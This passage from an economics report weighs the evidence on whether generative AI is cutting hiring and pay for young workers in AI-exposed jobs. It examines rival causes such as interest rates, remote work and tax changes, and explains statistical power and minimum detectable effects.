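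Starting pay avoids part of this problem and can change quickly, since an employer can offer the next recruit less without cutting any current employee's salary. But if employers with fewer openings hire only the strongest applicants, starting pay may hold steady or even rise while most applicants get no offer. The signal is most useful when analysts compare people with similar qualifications in similar jobs.

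Following people who stay with the same employer removes the effect of hiring. But the signal develops slowly, because employers rarely cut base pay and more often give smaller raises. If raises in exposed jobs fall from 4 to 3 percent a year, the gap is only about 3 percent after three years. Tracking only people who stay also leaves out those most affected. In Pennsylvania, workers who kept their jobs at shrinking firms lost about a fifth as much in earnings as those who left.

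The change in pay when people switch employers should show weaker outside offers sooner. But people usually switch only if an offer is good, so the average gain can hold steady while fewer people switch. Analysts therefore also need to count how many people switch, as with the downgrading index.

Hours can fall before pay rates do. The Dutch results show why tracking hours matters, since data on daily wages alone would not have shown most of the losses. But the official sources described earlier don't track hours well for individual occupations.

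Bonuses are easier to cut than salaries, so total pay can fall even while base pay rises. If an analyst with a $100,000 salary and a $30,000 bonus gets a 3 percent raise but loses half the bonus, total pay falls from $130,000 to $118,000, or about 9 percent. But bonuses also vary with profits and share prices, so a single bad year is weak evidence of displacement by AI. State wage records normally include bonuses but don't list workers' occupations.

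Starting pay and the pay of people who stay are probably the most practical of these measures, because payroll records can provide both within weeks. Neither measures displacement well without data on hiring.

### What pay data show so far

The ADP payroll records show little difference in base pay between more and less exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked whether a changing mix of workers was hiding an effect. Among people who stayed at the same firm, real base pay grew more slowly in more exposed jobs, but this was not specific to young workers. Starting pay for young recruits was not obviously related to exposure, and for older recruits it rose slightly faster in exposed jobs. These differences were all small compared with the gap of about 20 percentage points in young workers' employment growth.

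This is good evidence against a large fall in salaries at the firms in the sample, but not against a fall in total pay. The data leave out bonuses, overtime, commissions, tips and company shares. Bonuses and shares make up much of the pay in some highly exposed, well-paid jobs. The sample also includes only full-time workers, so it can't show people moving to part-time hours.

Other researchers have found a clearer slowdown. Ahn and Carollo, for example, found that the faster wage growth typical of exposed occupations had roughly halved. The largest estimate comes from *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a July report from the investment firm Apollo. They compared average pay in 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and classed 11 of them as highly exposed, based on use of Claude. They report that real pay in those 11 grew 6.7 percentage points less than in the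 others after 2023, with no detectable change in employment. They conclude that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down wages.

The true gap is probably much smaller. When Edlich and Slok lowered the score needed to count as highly exposed from 0.5 to 0.4, the estimate fell to 1.9 percent. When they raised it to 0.6, the estimate was 1.7 percent and no longer statistically significant. They take this to mean that stricter definitions pick out more affected jobs, but if so, the strictest definition should have produced the largest effect.

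The report may also misdescribe the 6.7 percent. It includes an estimate for blue-collar jobs, but none of the 11 occupations is blue-collar, so comparing those 11 with the rest could not have produced that estimate. The calculation may have used the exposure score, which runs from 0 to 1. The 6.7 percent would then be the gap between an occupation that scored 1 and one that scored 0. The 11 occupations average about 0.63 and the others about 0.16, so the gap between the two groups would be only about 3 percent.

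The report's own list of occupations also suggests a modest effect. Between 2022 and 2024, real pay rose in 4 of the 11 exposed occupations. The simple average for all 11 fell by 0.9 percent, while it rose by 0.4 percent for the others. The report's most striking figure, a 24.3 percent relative decline for service workers, appears to depend on one highly exposed occupation, medical transcriptionists, whose real pay fell by 1.5 percent over those two years.

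Apollo may hold investments whose value depends on how AI affects companies, which is a reason to check its work. The sensitivity to the cut-off is a stronger reason for doubt. The report also has no data on individual firms' profits or productivity, so it can't show that employers kept the gains. In its favour, hiring fewer beginners would normally push average pay up, so even a small relative decline deserves attention. That decline and the slower pay growth among people who stayed at ADP's client firms make a pay slowdown of a few percent in exposed jobs plausible, though much less certain than the fall in hiring of young people.

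### Why pay may rise or fall

Even perfect pay data would be hard to interpret as a warning, because automation can raise or lower wages. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Autor and Thompson (2025), who treat a job as a bundle of tasks that need different amounts of expertise. Automating the tasks that need little expertise can reduce employment but raise wages, because fewer people can do the harder work that remains. Automating the expert tasks can lower wages by opening the job to more people.

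Suppose a loan officer fills in forms and judges whether borrowers will repay. If AI fills in the forms, the bank may need fewer loan officers, but it will want people with good judgement and may pay them more. If AI judges the borrowers, the bank can hire people with less training to handle the forms, and pay is likely to fall. The job could have the same exposure score in both cases.

Little change in average pay could therefore mean that these two effects are cancelling out, or that wages have not yet had time to adjust. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider both explanations possible.

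Two occupations in the Apollo report show that pay alone can be a misleading signal. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of computer programmers fell by 17 percent and their real pay by 6 percent. Employment of data entry keyers fell by 14 percent, but their real pay rose by 3 percent, so a warning system that looked for falling pay would have missed them. Their pay may have risen because the remaining work needed more skill, or only because fewer low-paid beginners were left in the average.

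## Separating AI from other causes

Hiring, pay and the rank of young people's jobs could all have worsened without AI. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates steeply in March 2022, companies ended a hiring boom that had started during the pandemic, and much office work became partly remote. These changes happened around the time of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and affected many of the jobs rated as highly exposed to AI. Economists therefore look for comparisons in which the other causes cancel out.

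### The triple comparison

Researchers usually start with the gap in employment growth between young people in exposed jobs and young people in other jobs. A slump in office work would widen that gap even if AI did nothing, so they also measure the gap for older workers and subtract it. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, write this triple comparison in logarithms:

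R = [log(young, exposed) − log(young, other)] − [log(older, exposed) − log(older, other)]

Each term is the log of the number of people employed, and the estimate is the change in R between two dates. Here is an invented example:

| | 2022 | 2026 | Change in log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed jobs | 100,000 | 88,000 | −0.128 |
| Young, other jobs | 100,000 | 105,000 | +0.049 |
| Older, exposed jobs | 400,000 | 412,000 | +0.030 |
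| Older, other jobs | 400,000 | 420,000 | +0.049 |

(−0.128 − 0.049) − (0.030 − 0.049) ≈ −0.16

A log change of −0.16 is a fall of about 15 percent. If a slump also removed a tenth of exposed jobs at every age, the log changes in both exposed rows would drop by a further 0.105, but the result would still be −0.16.

That figure is the effect of AI only if, without AI, the ratio of exposed to other jobs would have changed by the same proportion for young and older workers, so nothing else can have hit young people in exposed jobs especially hard. AI must also not have affected employment in the comparison groups. If it led employers to hire additional experienced staff for exposed jobs, the older workers' gain would appear in the result as a loss for the young.

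A hiring freeze can break these conditions even if employers treat every age alike. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at each age from 22 to 65. For a year, nobody is hired or loses a job. The group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter because no new 22-year-olds arrive, while each older group gains as many people from birthdays as it loses. If only exposed jobs had such a freeze, the triple comparison would show a large loss for the young even without AI. The arithmetic is correct, though both economists work for Google, which sells AI.

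Younger and older people in exposed jobs may also work in different occupations. If most of the younger workers are programmers and most of the older ones are bookkeepers, a slump in software will look like an effect of age. Estimates can therefore depend heavily on how researchers combine the data. In the Current Population Survey (CPS), Meng and Chen's estimate for July 2025 to September 2026 is −0.127 when they total each group's employment, but −0.020, indistinguishable from zero, when they give every combination of occupation, state and month equal weight. In the Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI), the two methods give nearly the same decline, −0.156 and −0.162.

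Finally, the work labeled "exposed" has to stay the same throughout the period studied. Wang and colleagues found that advertised jobs have become less exposed to AI since late 2023, and that about 39 percent of the fall came from employers rewriting the tasks within similar jobs. An occupation may therefore be less exposed than it was in 2022, even if its exposure score hasn't changed.

### The same comparison in earlier downturns

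Meng and Chen also made the triple comparison for two periods before generative AI existed. They used QWI records from the same 21 states, the same list of exposed industries, and workers aged 22 to 24 and 35 to 44. The table gives changes in log employment:

| | 2000 to early 2004 | 2007 to early 2011 | 2022 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −0.108 | −0.259 | −0.143 |
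| Young, other industries | +0.062 | −0.090 | +0.082 |
| Older, exposed industries | −0.068 | −0.077 | +0.023 |
| Older, other industries | −0.065 | −0.101 | +0.069 |
| **Triple comparison** | **−0.168** | **−0.193** | **−0.178** |
| Standard error | 0.047 | 0.037 | 0.046 |

The results are almost the same in all three periods. Chatbots cannot have caused the declines after 2000 and 2007, so a gap of this size is not in itself evidence that AI is the cause. Young people in these industries seem to do badly whenever hiring is weak.

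The recent decline is unusual, though, for a period without a recession. Meng and Chen repeated the calculation for 30 three-year windows between 2004 and 2019 that avoided the 2008 recession. The typical result was +0.055, and nearly all fell between −0.084 and +0.083. Exposed industries also shed older workers in the two earlier downturns, but their employment of older workers has recently held steady or grown slightly. The recent pattern therefore looks like the effect of a recession, but only on young workers. A long hiring slump without a recession could perhaps produce this pattern, and hiring has been weak for all ages since 2022.

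Another test by Meng and Chen suggests that the decline may be linked more to broad sectors than to AI exposure. They randomly reassigned the exposure labels many times. A gap as large as the real one appeared in about 0.2 percent of trials when any industry could receive any label, but in 12 percent when labels were reshuffled only within sectors such as finance. Meng and Chen designed the historical and random-label tests after seeing their main results, so the tests deserve less weight than ones planned in advance.

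### When the decline began

If AI caused the decline, the decline should have begun only once employers could use AI or expected to. A difference that was already developing before then is called a pre-trend. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, looked for a pre-trend in US unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025. For each state and each of 22 broad occupational groups, they divided the number of people claiming benefits by the number employed.

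The rate of unemployment claims is usually much lower in work exposed to AI, such as computing, than in unexposed work, such as construction. The difference began to narrow in early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. In the most exposed groups, the rate rose before ChatGPT's release and levelled off afterwards, when AI should have started to push it up.

Benefit claims are a weak test of the entry-level signal, because people looking for a first job usually can't claim. Early 2022 was also an unusually good time for exposed workers, so part of the rise in claims was a return to normal. Frank and colleagues therefore followed graduates through more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. The classes of 2021 and 2022 got a smaller share of the jobs most exposed to AI than the classes of 2013 to 2020 had at the same stage, and the shortfall began before ChatGPT's release.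 But these classes also got a smaller share of well-paid jobs regardless of exposure, which suggests that the job market was weak for graduates in general.

Iscenko and Curto Millet found that job advertisements in the most exposed fifth of occupations also peaked early, in March and April 2022. New York Fed economists, in Liberty Street Economics' *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), found that the relative decline began before 2022 and stopped growing after 2023. Iscenko and Curto Millet also found that almost half of the fall in the number of young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, before OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for large companies that August.

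Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept the pre-trend but argue that it can't explain the later decline. In the ADP payroll records, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth during the pandemic, peaking in mid-2020. By November 2022, relative employment was back to about its 2018 and 2019 level, and it has since fallen about 17 points below that. If the decline were only the pandemic boom unwinding, it should have stopped in late 2022.

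Companies that had hired too many people might then have cut hiring too far. That explanation becomes harder to believe as the years pass, because workers soon age out of a four-year age group. An overstaffed company would not normally need three and a half years to eliminate a surplus of 23-year-olds.

The Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) also concede part of the argument about timing in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. They report that the decline becomes notable only in 2024 once they account for events that affect a whole firm, and they attribute the earlier decline at least partly to causes other than AI.

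In public data, much of the change comes later still. Meng and Chen's CPS estimate is −0.018 for November 2022 to June 2025, but −0.127 since July 2025. Their QWI estimate is −0.076 for 2023 to mid-2025 and −0.156 for the second half of 2025. The margins of error are wide, especially in the CPS, so the larger recent estimates may not reflect a sudden break. Still, a decline that grows in 2025 and 2026 fits the spread of more capable AI tools better than a shock from 2022. Other causes probably started the decline, and any large contribution from AI probably came later.

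### Holding rival causes constant

Another way to test a rival cause is to compare occupations that it affects equally but that differ in exposure to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations by each of several rival causes and then estimated the gap again for workers aged 22 to 25. The table shows how far employment growth in the most exposed fifth of jobs fell behind growth in the least exposed fifth between November 2022 and June 2026:

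| What the comparison holds constant | Gap (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Whether the work can be done remotely | −17.3 | 4.0 |
| How often job advertisements offer remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| Interest rates, remote work offers and graduates together | −8.0 | 5.7 |

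The estimate shrinks from −18 points without controls to about −9 points with a control for education and −8 points with all three controls. The last estimate is no longer statistically significant. Its 95 percent range runs from about −19 to +3 points, so it is compatible both with no effect and with an effect as large as the original estimate.

### Interest rates

Higher interest rates are a plausible cause because jobs exposed to AI are concentrated in a few sectors. Iscenko and Curto Millet find that 38 percent of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance or professional services, compared with under 2 percent in the least exposed fifth. They argue that these sectors are especially sensitive to borrowing costs and uncertainty. Advertisements for exposed jobs also fell more than those for other jobs in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the reason.

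Frank and colleagues found that the gap in benefit claims narrowed in step with the Federal Reserve's interest rate. Their model showed a large and highly significant effect after ChatGPT's release, but that effect almost disappeared once they allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to the interest rate. Studies that use November 2022 as a starting date may therefore mistake the effects of interest rates for those of AI, although this finding concerns claims by people of all ages, not the hiring of beginners.

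The payroll results point the other way, since controlling for interest rates changes the gap by only 0.1 points. But the control may not work well. Both sides cite the same study, by Zens and colleagues. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite its finding that rate changes hit people with easily automated tasks harder. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used its estimates for individual occupations and found that AI-exposed jobs were less sensitive to rates than average, partly because construction is very sensitive to rates but barely exposed to AI. Those estimates come from rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflect effects on goods industries, so they may be a poor guide to office work in 2022. Meng and Chen's own measure was too weak to rule interest rates in or out.

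In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker estimates that unexpected changes in monetary policy up to 2023 may account for up to a quarter of young workers' relative employment decline through mid-2025. That would be at most 3 percentage points of the 12 percent fall in the industries most exposed to AI. Tucker found no evidence that interest rates explain the rapid drop in hires, and highly exposed industries were not especially sensitive to rates on average.

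Interest rates have also stabilised and then fallen, while the gap in the payroll data has kept widening. This makes interest rates an unlikely main cause of the decline since 2024, although employers may be slow to start hiring again after rates fall.

The order of events was similar in Sweden, where the central bank started raising interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT appeared. Researchers writing in the online economics magazine ProMarket attribute the overall fall in Swedish job advertisements to monetary policy, but conclude that AI is changing who gets hired. If they are right, job advertisements and the age mix of staff measure different things, which would help explain why American studies of the two have produced conflicting results.

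### Technology hiring, taxes and students' choices

Several other explanations apply mainly to software. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. A US tax change also made developers more expensive from 2022. Companies could previously deduct software development costs, including developers' salaries, in the year they paid them. The new rule made them spread the deduction over five years, so a company that spent all its income on developers could owe tax even though it had made no profit.

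Frank and colleagues mention the tax rule as a possible cause but know of no peer-reviewed estimate of its effect on jobs. The rule's timing fits the early decline but fits the later decline less well, because the gap kept widening after Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested all such explanations at once by leaving technology out of their analysis. The gap for young workers was essentially the same without computer occupations and only slightly smaller without technology firms. Tax changes and overhiring may well explain much of what happened to young programmers, but they can't explain a similar pattern among office clerks and customer service staff.

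Employment of young programmers could fall without displacement if fewer students studied computing, because employers who wanted as many programmers as before would have fewer to hire. Pay offers a way to tell the difference, since employers competing for scarce graduates should offer more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues name a smaller supply as one possible reason for the faster pay growth among young software developers, but young people's pay did not rise faster across the jobs most exposed to AI.

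Changes in enrolment can't have caused much of the decline in young programmers' employment that was visible by 2024. Someone who avoided computing because of ChatGPT would normally have started a different degree in autumn 2023 at the earliest and would finish in 2027, although some students switched subjects partway through. Enrolment will matter more from 2027, and analysts will then need graduate numbers by subject to tell whether employers want fewer young programmers or fewer people are training as programmers.

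### Remote work

Remote work is a more serious alternative explanation. Beginners are harder to supervise from a distance and learn less from colleagues they rarely meet, so an employer with a remote team may prefer experienced people. The jobs that suit remote work are also largely those that AI can help with. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) found a rank correlation of 0.77 between suitability for remote work and AI exposure across 683 occupations. Squaring the correlation gives 0.59, so only about 41 percent of the variation in AI exposure ranks is independent of suitability for remote work.

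Lambert and Schindler used 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they considered AI exposure alone, a one-standard-deviation increase was associated with a fall of 1.34 percentage points in the junior share of new hires after 2022. Adding remote work to the model reduced that estimate to 0.41 points. The estimate for remote work changed less, from 1.69 points alone to 1.42 with AI included. Comparisons between groups of jobs within firms gave similar results.

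When a model includes two overlapping causes, it tends to attribute too much of the effect to the one measured more accurately. Lambert and Schindler simulated this problem and concluded that the AI scores would have to be implausibly inaccurate for it to produce their result. They also found that firms that had advertised remote work in 2021 and 2022 later reduced junior hiring by more than otherwise similar firms. They had no equivalent record of which firms had adopted AI, so they could not make the same comparison for AI.

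Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026), in *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, estimate that remote work can explain 64 percent of the rise in unemployment among young graduates. In jobs that can be remote, unemployment rose by almost one percentage point among young graduates and fell slightly among older ones, according to Michigan Public's *Remote work -- not AI -- has sidelined recent college graduates, research finds* (2026). This is much like the triple comparison, with remote work in place of AI, and it has the same weakness. Most jobs that can be remote are also exposed to AI, so the age gap alone can't show which is responsible.

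Payroll data give less support to remote work as the explanation. Controlling for remote work reduces the gap only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that, among jobs people can't easily do from home, young people's employment grew more slowly in those more exposed to AI, such as bank teller and receptionist. When they applied Lambert and Schindler's method to payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in young people's share of hires. The two studies therefore seem to disagree because they use different data. Lambert and Schindler identify hires from online résumés and estimate seniority from job titles and career histories, while payroll records give workers' ages.

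The two causes may also work together. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that remote work split junior office jobs into separate digital tasks, which AI could then take over. There is some evidence that firms with more remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. If remote work did open the way for AI, holding it constant removes part of AI's effect, and Lambert and Schindler's estimate of 0.41 points would be too low.

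### Education as a rival cause or a channel

Of the controls, education changes the payroll estimate most and is the hardest to interpret. It could be a rival cause, since recent graduates may have learned less when the pandemic disrupted schools and universities, and demand for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. If so, the 9-point gap is the better estimate.

Jobs that need a degree may also be exposed to AI because degrees teach mainly codified knowledge, which chatbots reproduce well. Suppose AI cuts young people's employment by 20 percent in every job that needs a degree and has no effect on other jobs. An analyst who controlled for education by comparing graduate jobs only with other graduate jobs would find no effect, because employment had fallen by 20 percent in all of them. In that case the estimate of 18 points is the better one.

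Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as the ends of a range. The data can't narrow it much, because hardly any jobs with little exposure to AI employ many graduates. In the least exposed fifth, graduates make up no more than 35 percent of any occupation.

In occupations where under 30 percent of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell in the jobs most exposed to AI and grew in the least exposed. Workers aged up to 30 showed a similar divergence. A weak job market for graduates can't easily explain this. But in occupations where more than 70 percent have degrees, employment fell overall and exposure made little difference. AI may have affected all of these jobs, or something else may have hurt graduates.

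Comparing people with the same education helps separate AI from other causes. When Meng and Chen limited their CPS sample to graduates, their estimate for the period since July 2025 was −0.122, almost the same as for the full sample. With a standard error of 0.083, this is only weak evidence that AI exposure matters among graduates too.

Frank and colleagues tested this mechanism more directly, using 3 million university syllabi. If AI had made codified skills worthless, graduates whose courses covered many AI-exposed tasks should have struggled most. Instead, these graduates found first jobs faster than others after ChatGPT's release. But the differences were small, students choose their own courses, and the syllabi ended in 2017. The study also found that the extra pay associated with a more exposed first job shrank by about 70 percent after the release, which fits the AI explanation better.

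### Firms that adopt AI

Comparisons between occupations can't show whether the employers that cut hiring were the ones using AI. Some researchers therefore compare firms that adopt AI with firms that don't. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, economists at Harvard, identified American adopters by their job ads for people to integrate generative AI into the business. From the first quarter of 2023, junior employment at these firms fell relative to other firms. As in the payroll data, the decline came from slower hiring, not more departures. But Frank and colleagues point out that in the study's overall figures, junior employment had already begun to fall behind senior employment in mid-2022.

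Research in Denmark, by contrast, found no effect on earnings or hours. Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use to official records of people's jobs and pay. According to Iscenko and Curto Millet, the estimates were precise, and workplaces that adopted AI neither created nor cut more jobs than others. Young people's employment did fall in Denmark, but comparing adopters with non-adopters showed no sign that AI was the reason. Frank and colleagues describe a second round of the research, which found almost universal chatbot use at workplaces that supported it and still no measurable effect on earnings.

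The two studies' results may differ because they define adoption differently. Employees at a Danish firm that encourages chatbots may write emails faster while their jobs stay the same. An American firm that hires a specialist to build AI into its operations probably plans a larger change. Other evidence on adopters is also mixed. Meng and Chen cite research by Baird and colleagues that links adoption of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, to more hiring of entry-level software engineers.

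A deeper problem is that adopters already differed from non-adopters. The second Danish round found that pay differed between chatbot users and non-users before ChatGPT existed. In the American study, the sign of adoption is itself a hiring decision, advertising for AI specialists. If a bank's new managers wanted a smaller, more senior staff, they might stop recruiting trainees and advertise for an AI specialist in the same month. The bank would count as an adopter with falling junior employment, although it might have cut the trainees anyway. Checking that adopters and other firms had similar trends beforehand doesn't rule this out if the change of plan comes at the same time as adoption.

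Other errors can hide a real effect. A company that uses AI without advertising for AI specialists counts as a non-adopter, which makes the two groups look more alike. A company may also stop hiring a year before its new system is ready, so the decline appears to come before adoption. Adopters can also take business from their rivals. If an adopter keeps all 1,000 of its junior staff while a competitor that loses customers to it cuts its own from 1,000 to 900, AI would appear to have saved junior jobs in the comparison, although it had eliminated 100.

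Better records would solve some of these problems. Meng and Chen want data on which posts employers refilled after someone left, linked to AI use measured before the decision. An experiment would be more convincing. A large employer could introduce an AI system in a randomly chosen half of its branches and compare how many beginners each half hired over the next two years. The results would still not include jobs lost at its competitors.

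## How large a decline must be before the data show it

The comparisons that best separate AI from other causes are often the least precise. In the ADP payroll records, for example, holding education constant raised the standard error of the gap for young workers from 3.6 to 5.3 percentage points. With estimates this noisy, a real decline can go unnoticed for years. A finding of "no significant effect" may therefore mean either that little has happened or that the estimate was too imprecise to detect a decline.

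### Standard errors and the smallest detectable change

A standard error measures how far an estimate typically lands from the true value by chance. Among workers aged 22 to 25, the most exposed fifth of jobs fell 17.9 points behind the least exposed fifth, with a standard error of 3.6. The 95 percent confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −25 to −11 points. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95 percent of such intervals would contain the true value. This interval excludes zero, so the gap is statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

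The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true change that a dataset would reveal with a stated probability, usually 80 percent. An estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant. If the true effect were exactly that size, chance would push about half of all estimates below the line, and researchers would miss the effect half the time. For an 80 percent chance of finding it, the true effect must be larger by another 0.84 standard errors:

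minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

For the payroll estimate, the smallest detectable gap is 2.8 × 3.6, or about 10 points. The gap reached 17.9 points in 43 months, growing by about 5 points a year. At that rate, it would have become detectable after roughly two years, in late 2024.

This assumes that the gap widened steadily from November 2022, which it probably didn't. It also applies the standard error for the whole 43 months to a shorter period. If occupations drift apart at random, the standard error grows roughly with the square root of time, and the gap would have been detectable after about 14 months. Researchers would also have needed to pick this comparison in advance. Detecting a gap doesn't show that AI caused it.

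The standard error is this large, despite a sample of millions of workers, mainly because the estimate compares about 600 occupations, which grow and shrink for many reasons. Adding more workers from the same occupations would hardly reduce it. Holding education constant raises the minimum detectable effect to 15 points and halves the pace of decline to about 2.5 points a year, so detection would take much longer, almost six years.

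Household surveys are noisier. Massenkoff and McCrory, the Anthropic researchers, found that young people's rate of starting exposed jobs had fallen by 14 percent, which was "just barely" significant. That implies a standard error of about 7 percent and a minimum detectable effect of about 20 percent. Hiring falls faster than headcount, which partly makes up for the noise. In the earlier example of 10,000 young workers, a 20 percent cut in hiring reduced headcount by 10 percent within a year, so the survey of hiring and the payroll count would have been about equally likely to detect the cut.

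Statistically significant estimates from noisy data also exaggerate the true effect. Suppose job starts actually fell by 7 percent. A survey with a standard error of 7 percentage points would find a significant fall only about one time in six, and each time the estimate would be at least 14 percent, double the true fall. The first significant result from a small survey is therefore likely to shrink as more data arrive.

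The Current Population Survey (CPS) is nearly useless for detecting employment declines in single occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that it includes between 23 and 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 each month. With 35 of them, the standard error of the count is about 17 percent (1 ÷ √35). The standard error of the change between two separate months is 24 percent, so employment would have to fall by two thirds for the survey to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Averaging over a year reduces the error, but by less than independent monthly samples would, because the survey interviews many of the same people repeatedly.

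| Comparison for workers aged 22 to 25 | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| ADP, most and least exposed fifths | 3.6 points | 10 points |
| The same, holding education constant | 5.3 points | 15 points |
| American Community Survey (ACS), most and least exposed fifths | 1.7 points | 5 points |
| ACS, professional, information and financial services only | 7.2 points | 20 points |
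| CPS, rate of starting exposed jobs | about 7% | about 20% |

The standard errors for the ACS and the ADP payroll data measure different things, so the smaller ACS figure does not show that the ACS is more precise. The ACS figure covers only sampling error. It leaves out differences in employment trends between occupations that have nothing to do with AI, which make up most of the ADP figure.

Very large samples create the opposite problem, because almost any difference is statistically significant. Frank and colleagues analysed the first jobs of about 1.26 million graduates, with standard errors of around 0.001 standard deviations. Adding the AI exposure of graduates' courses to the models explained only another 0.01 to 0.02 percent of the variation in outcomes such as starting pay and time spent looking for work. A warning system therefore needs a threshold for how large an effect must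 be to matter, as well as a significance test.

### When a few countries carry the result

The multiplier of 2.8 holds only when many separate units contribute to an estimate. Bertamini and colleagues replace it with a larger one when a few groups supply most of the information:

minimum detectable effect = (t₀.₉₇₅ + t₀.₈₀) × standard error

The two t values play the same role as 1.96 and 0.84, but they grow as the effective number of groups shrinks. Their sum, the multiplier, is 2.9 with 30 groups, 3.7 with five, 5.4 with three, and 14 with two.

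One study examined an index of hiring for AI skills in 24 European countries. A one standard deviation increase in the index was associated with employment growth about 0.5 points lower, a possible sign of displacement. But two or three countries accounted for most of the signal, so the effective number of groups was only 2.3, and the smallest effect the comparison could reliably detect was about 2.1 points. Across the versions of the analysis, that minimum was 1.8 to 4.5 times the estimate. More years of data from the same countries wouldn't solve this. An American study could have the same problem if programmers and customer service representatives supplied most of the contrast between exposed and other jobs.

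### What findings of no effect rule out

Several studies have compared employment in jobs more and less exposed to AI across all ages and found no clear difference. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, worked out how much displacement could have occurred without those studies detecting it. Their benchmark is an extreme case, "full conversion", in which employers turn all the time AI saves into job cuts.

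The time figures come from a quarterly online survey of American adults aged 18 to 64. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of work hours assisted by generative AI rose from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to 6.3 percent in the second quarter of 2026. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate that the time saved rose from 1.4 to 2.2 percent of all work hours over the same period. They asked people who had used AI for work in the past week how many more hours they would have needed without it.

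Based on the survey, AI saves an estimated 2.2 percent of work hours, about as many as 3.6 million American workers work. Each hour of work with AI saves about a third of an hour. These figures rely on people's guesses about how much time AI saves them. The survey also counts no savings for workers who don't use AI themselves, so it misses software that does a task with no employee involved.

Meng and Chen linked these figures to employment in a comparison first made by the Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale University. In approximate terms, the calculation has four steps:

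1. Between early 2022 and early 2026, employment in the exposed jobs grew 1.3 percent more than in the comparison jobs. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −5.0 to +7.6 percent.
2. If hours of AI use rise in proportion to observed exposure, AI's share of work hours was about 12.8 percentage points higher in the exposed jobs.
3. The largest loss within the interval is 5.0 percent. Dividing it by 12.8 gives 0.39, the largest percentage fall in employment for each percentage point of hours worked with AI.
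4. For the dates covered, the time saved per hour of AI use averaged 0.36. Under full conversion, employment would fall by 0.36 percent for each point.

The upper bound of 0.39 is above the benchmark of 0.36, so the data can't rule out full conversion, in which employers turn all the saved time into job cuts. Full conversion would have left employment in exposed work about 4.6 percent behind, and the interval extends to 5.0 percent. The best estimate is still a small relative gain, so this is not evidence that full conversion happened. The study's standard error was about 3.2 percent, which makes its minimum detectable effect 9 percent, nearly twice what full conversion would have produced.

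A second comparison, based on earlier work by Bharat Chandar, who co-wrote the ADP study, gave an upper bound of 0.45, above the benchmark of 0.35. A third comparison covered 686 occupations. Its standard error would have to fall by 51 to 64 percent to rule out full conversion, which would normally take four to eight times as much independent data.

The Budget Lab result is too close to the threshold to be strong evidence either way. One version, which removed a pre-pandemic trend, excluded full conversion in an earlier run but no longer did after Meng and Chen increased the number of simulated samples from 499 to almost 2 million. They also made several choices about the data after seeing the results.

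The assumption in the second step is a bigger weakness. Across 22 broad occupational groups, hours of AI use rose only about 0.23 times as steeply with exposure as the calculation assumes, though this estimate is imprecise. If the same were true of detailed occupations, full conversion would have opened a gap of only about 1 percent, which no current survey could detect. Such a weak relationship seems plausible because AI use is spread across many occupations. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) found that in more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI.

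Better figures on hours of AI use by occupation would help as much as better employment data. The existing figures are erratic. In architecture and engineering, Bick and colleagues estimated that AI saved 3.2 percent of work hours in the second quarter of 2025, 1.4 percent in the third and 3.9 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Working habits are unlikely to have changed that much in nine months, so most of the movement is probably noise.

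Massenkoff and McCrory used a simpler calculation for unemployment. They estimated that their method could detect a rise of about 1 percentage point in the unemployment rate of the most exposed quarter of workers, relative to workers with no exposure. A doubling from 3 to 6 percent, comparable to the national increase in the 2007 to 2009 recession, should be easy to see. One percentage point of the most exposed group is about 425,000 people. Even if all 300,000 people whom employers did not hire in the earlier example stayed unemployed, and the survey assigned them all to exposed occupations, the rate would rise by only 0.7 points.

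Anthropic called its figure a ballpark estimate that would change as data came in. Meng and Chen's version, which runs to January 2026, found a rise of 0.21 points, with an interval from −0.15 to +0.58. The width of that interval implies a minimum detectable effect of about 0.5 points. At that threshold, the 300,000 missing hires would be detectable, but only under the same extreme assumptions.

### Watching a series month by month

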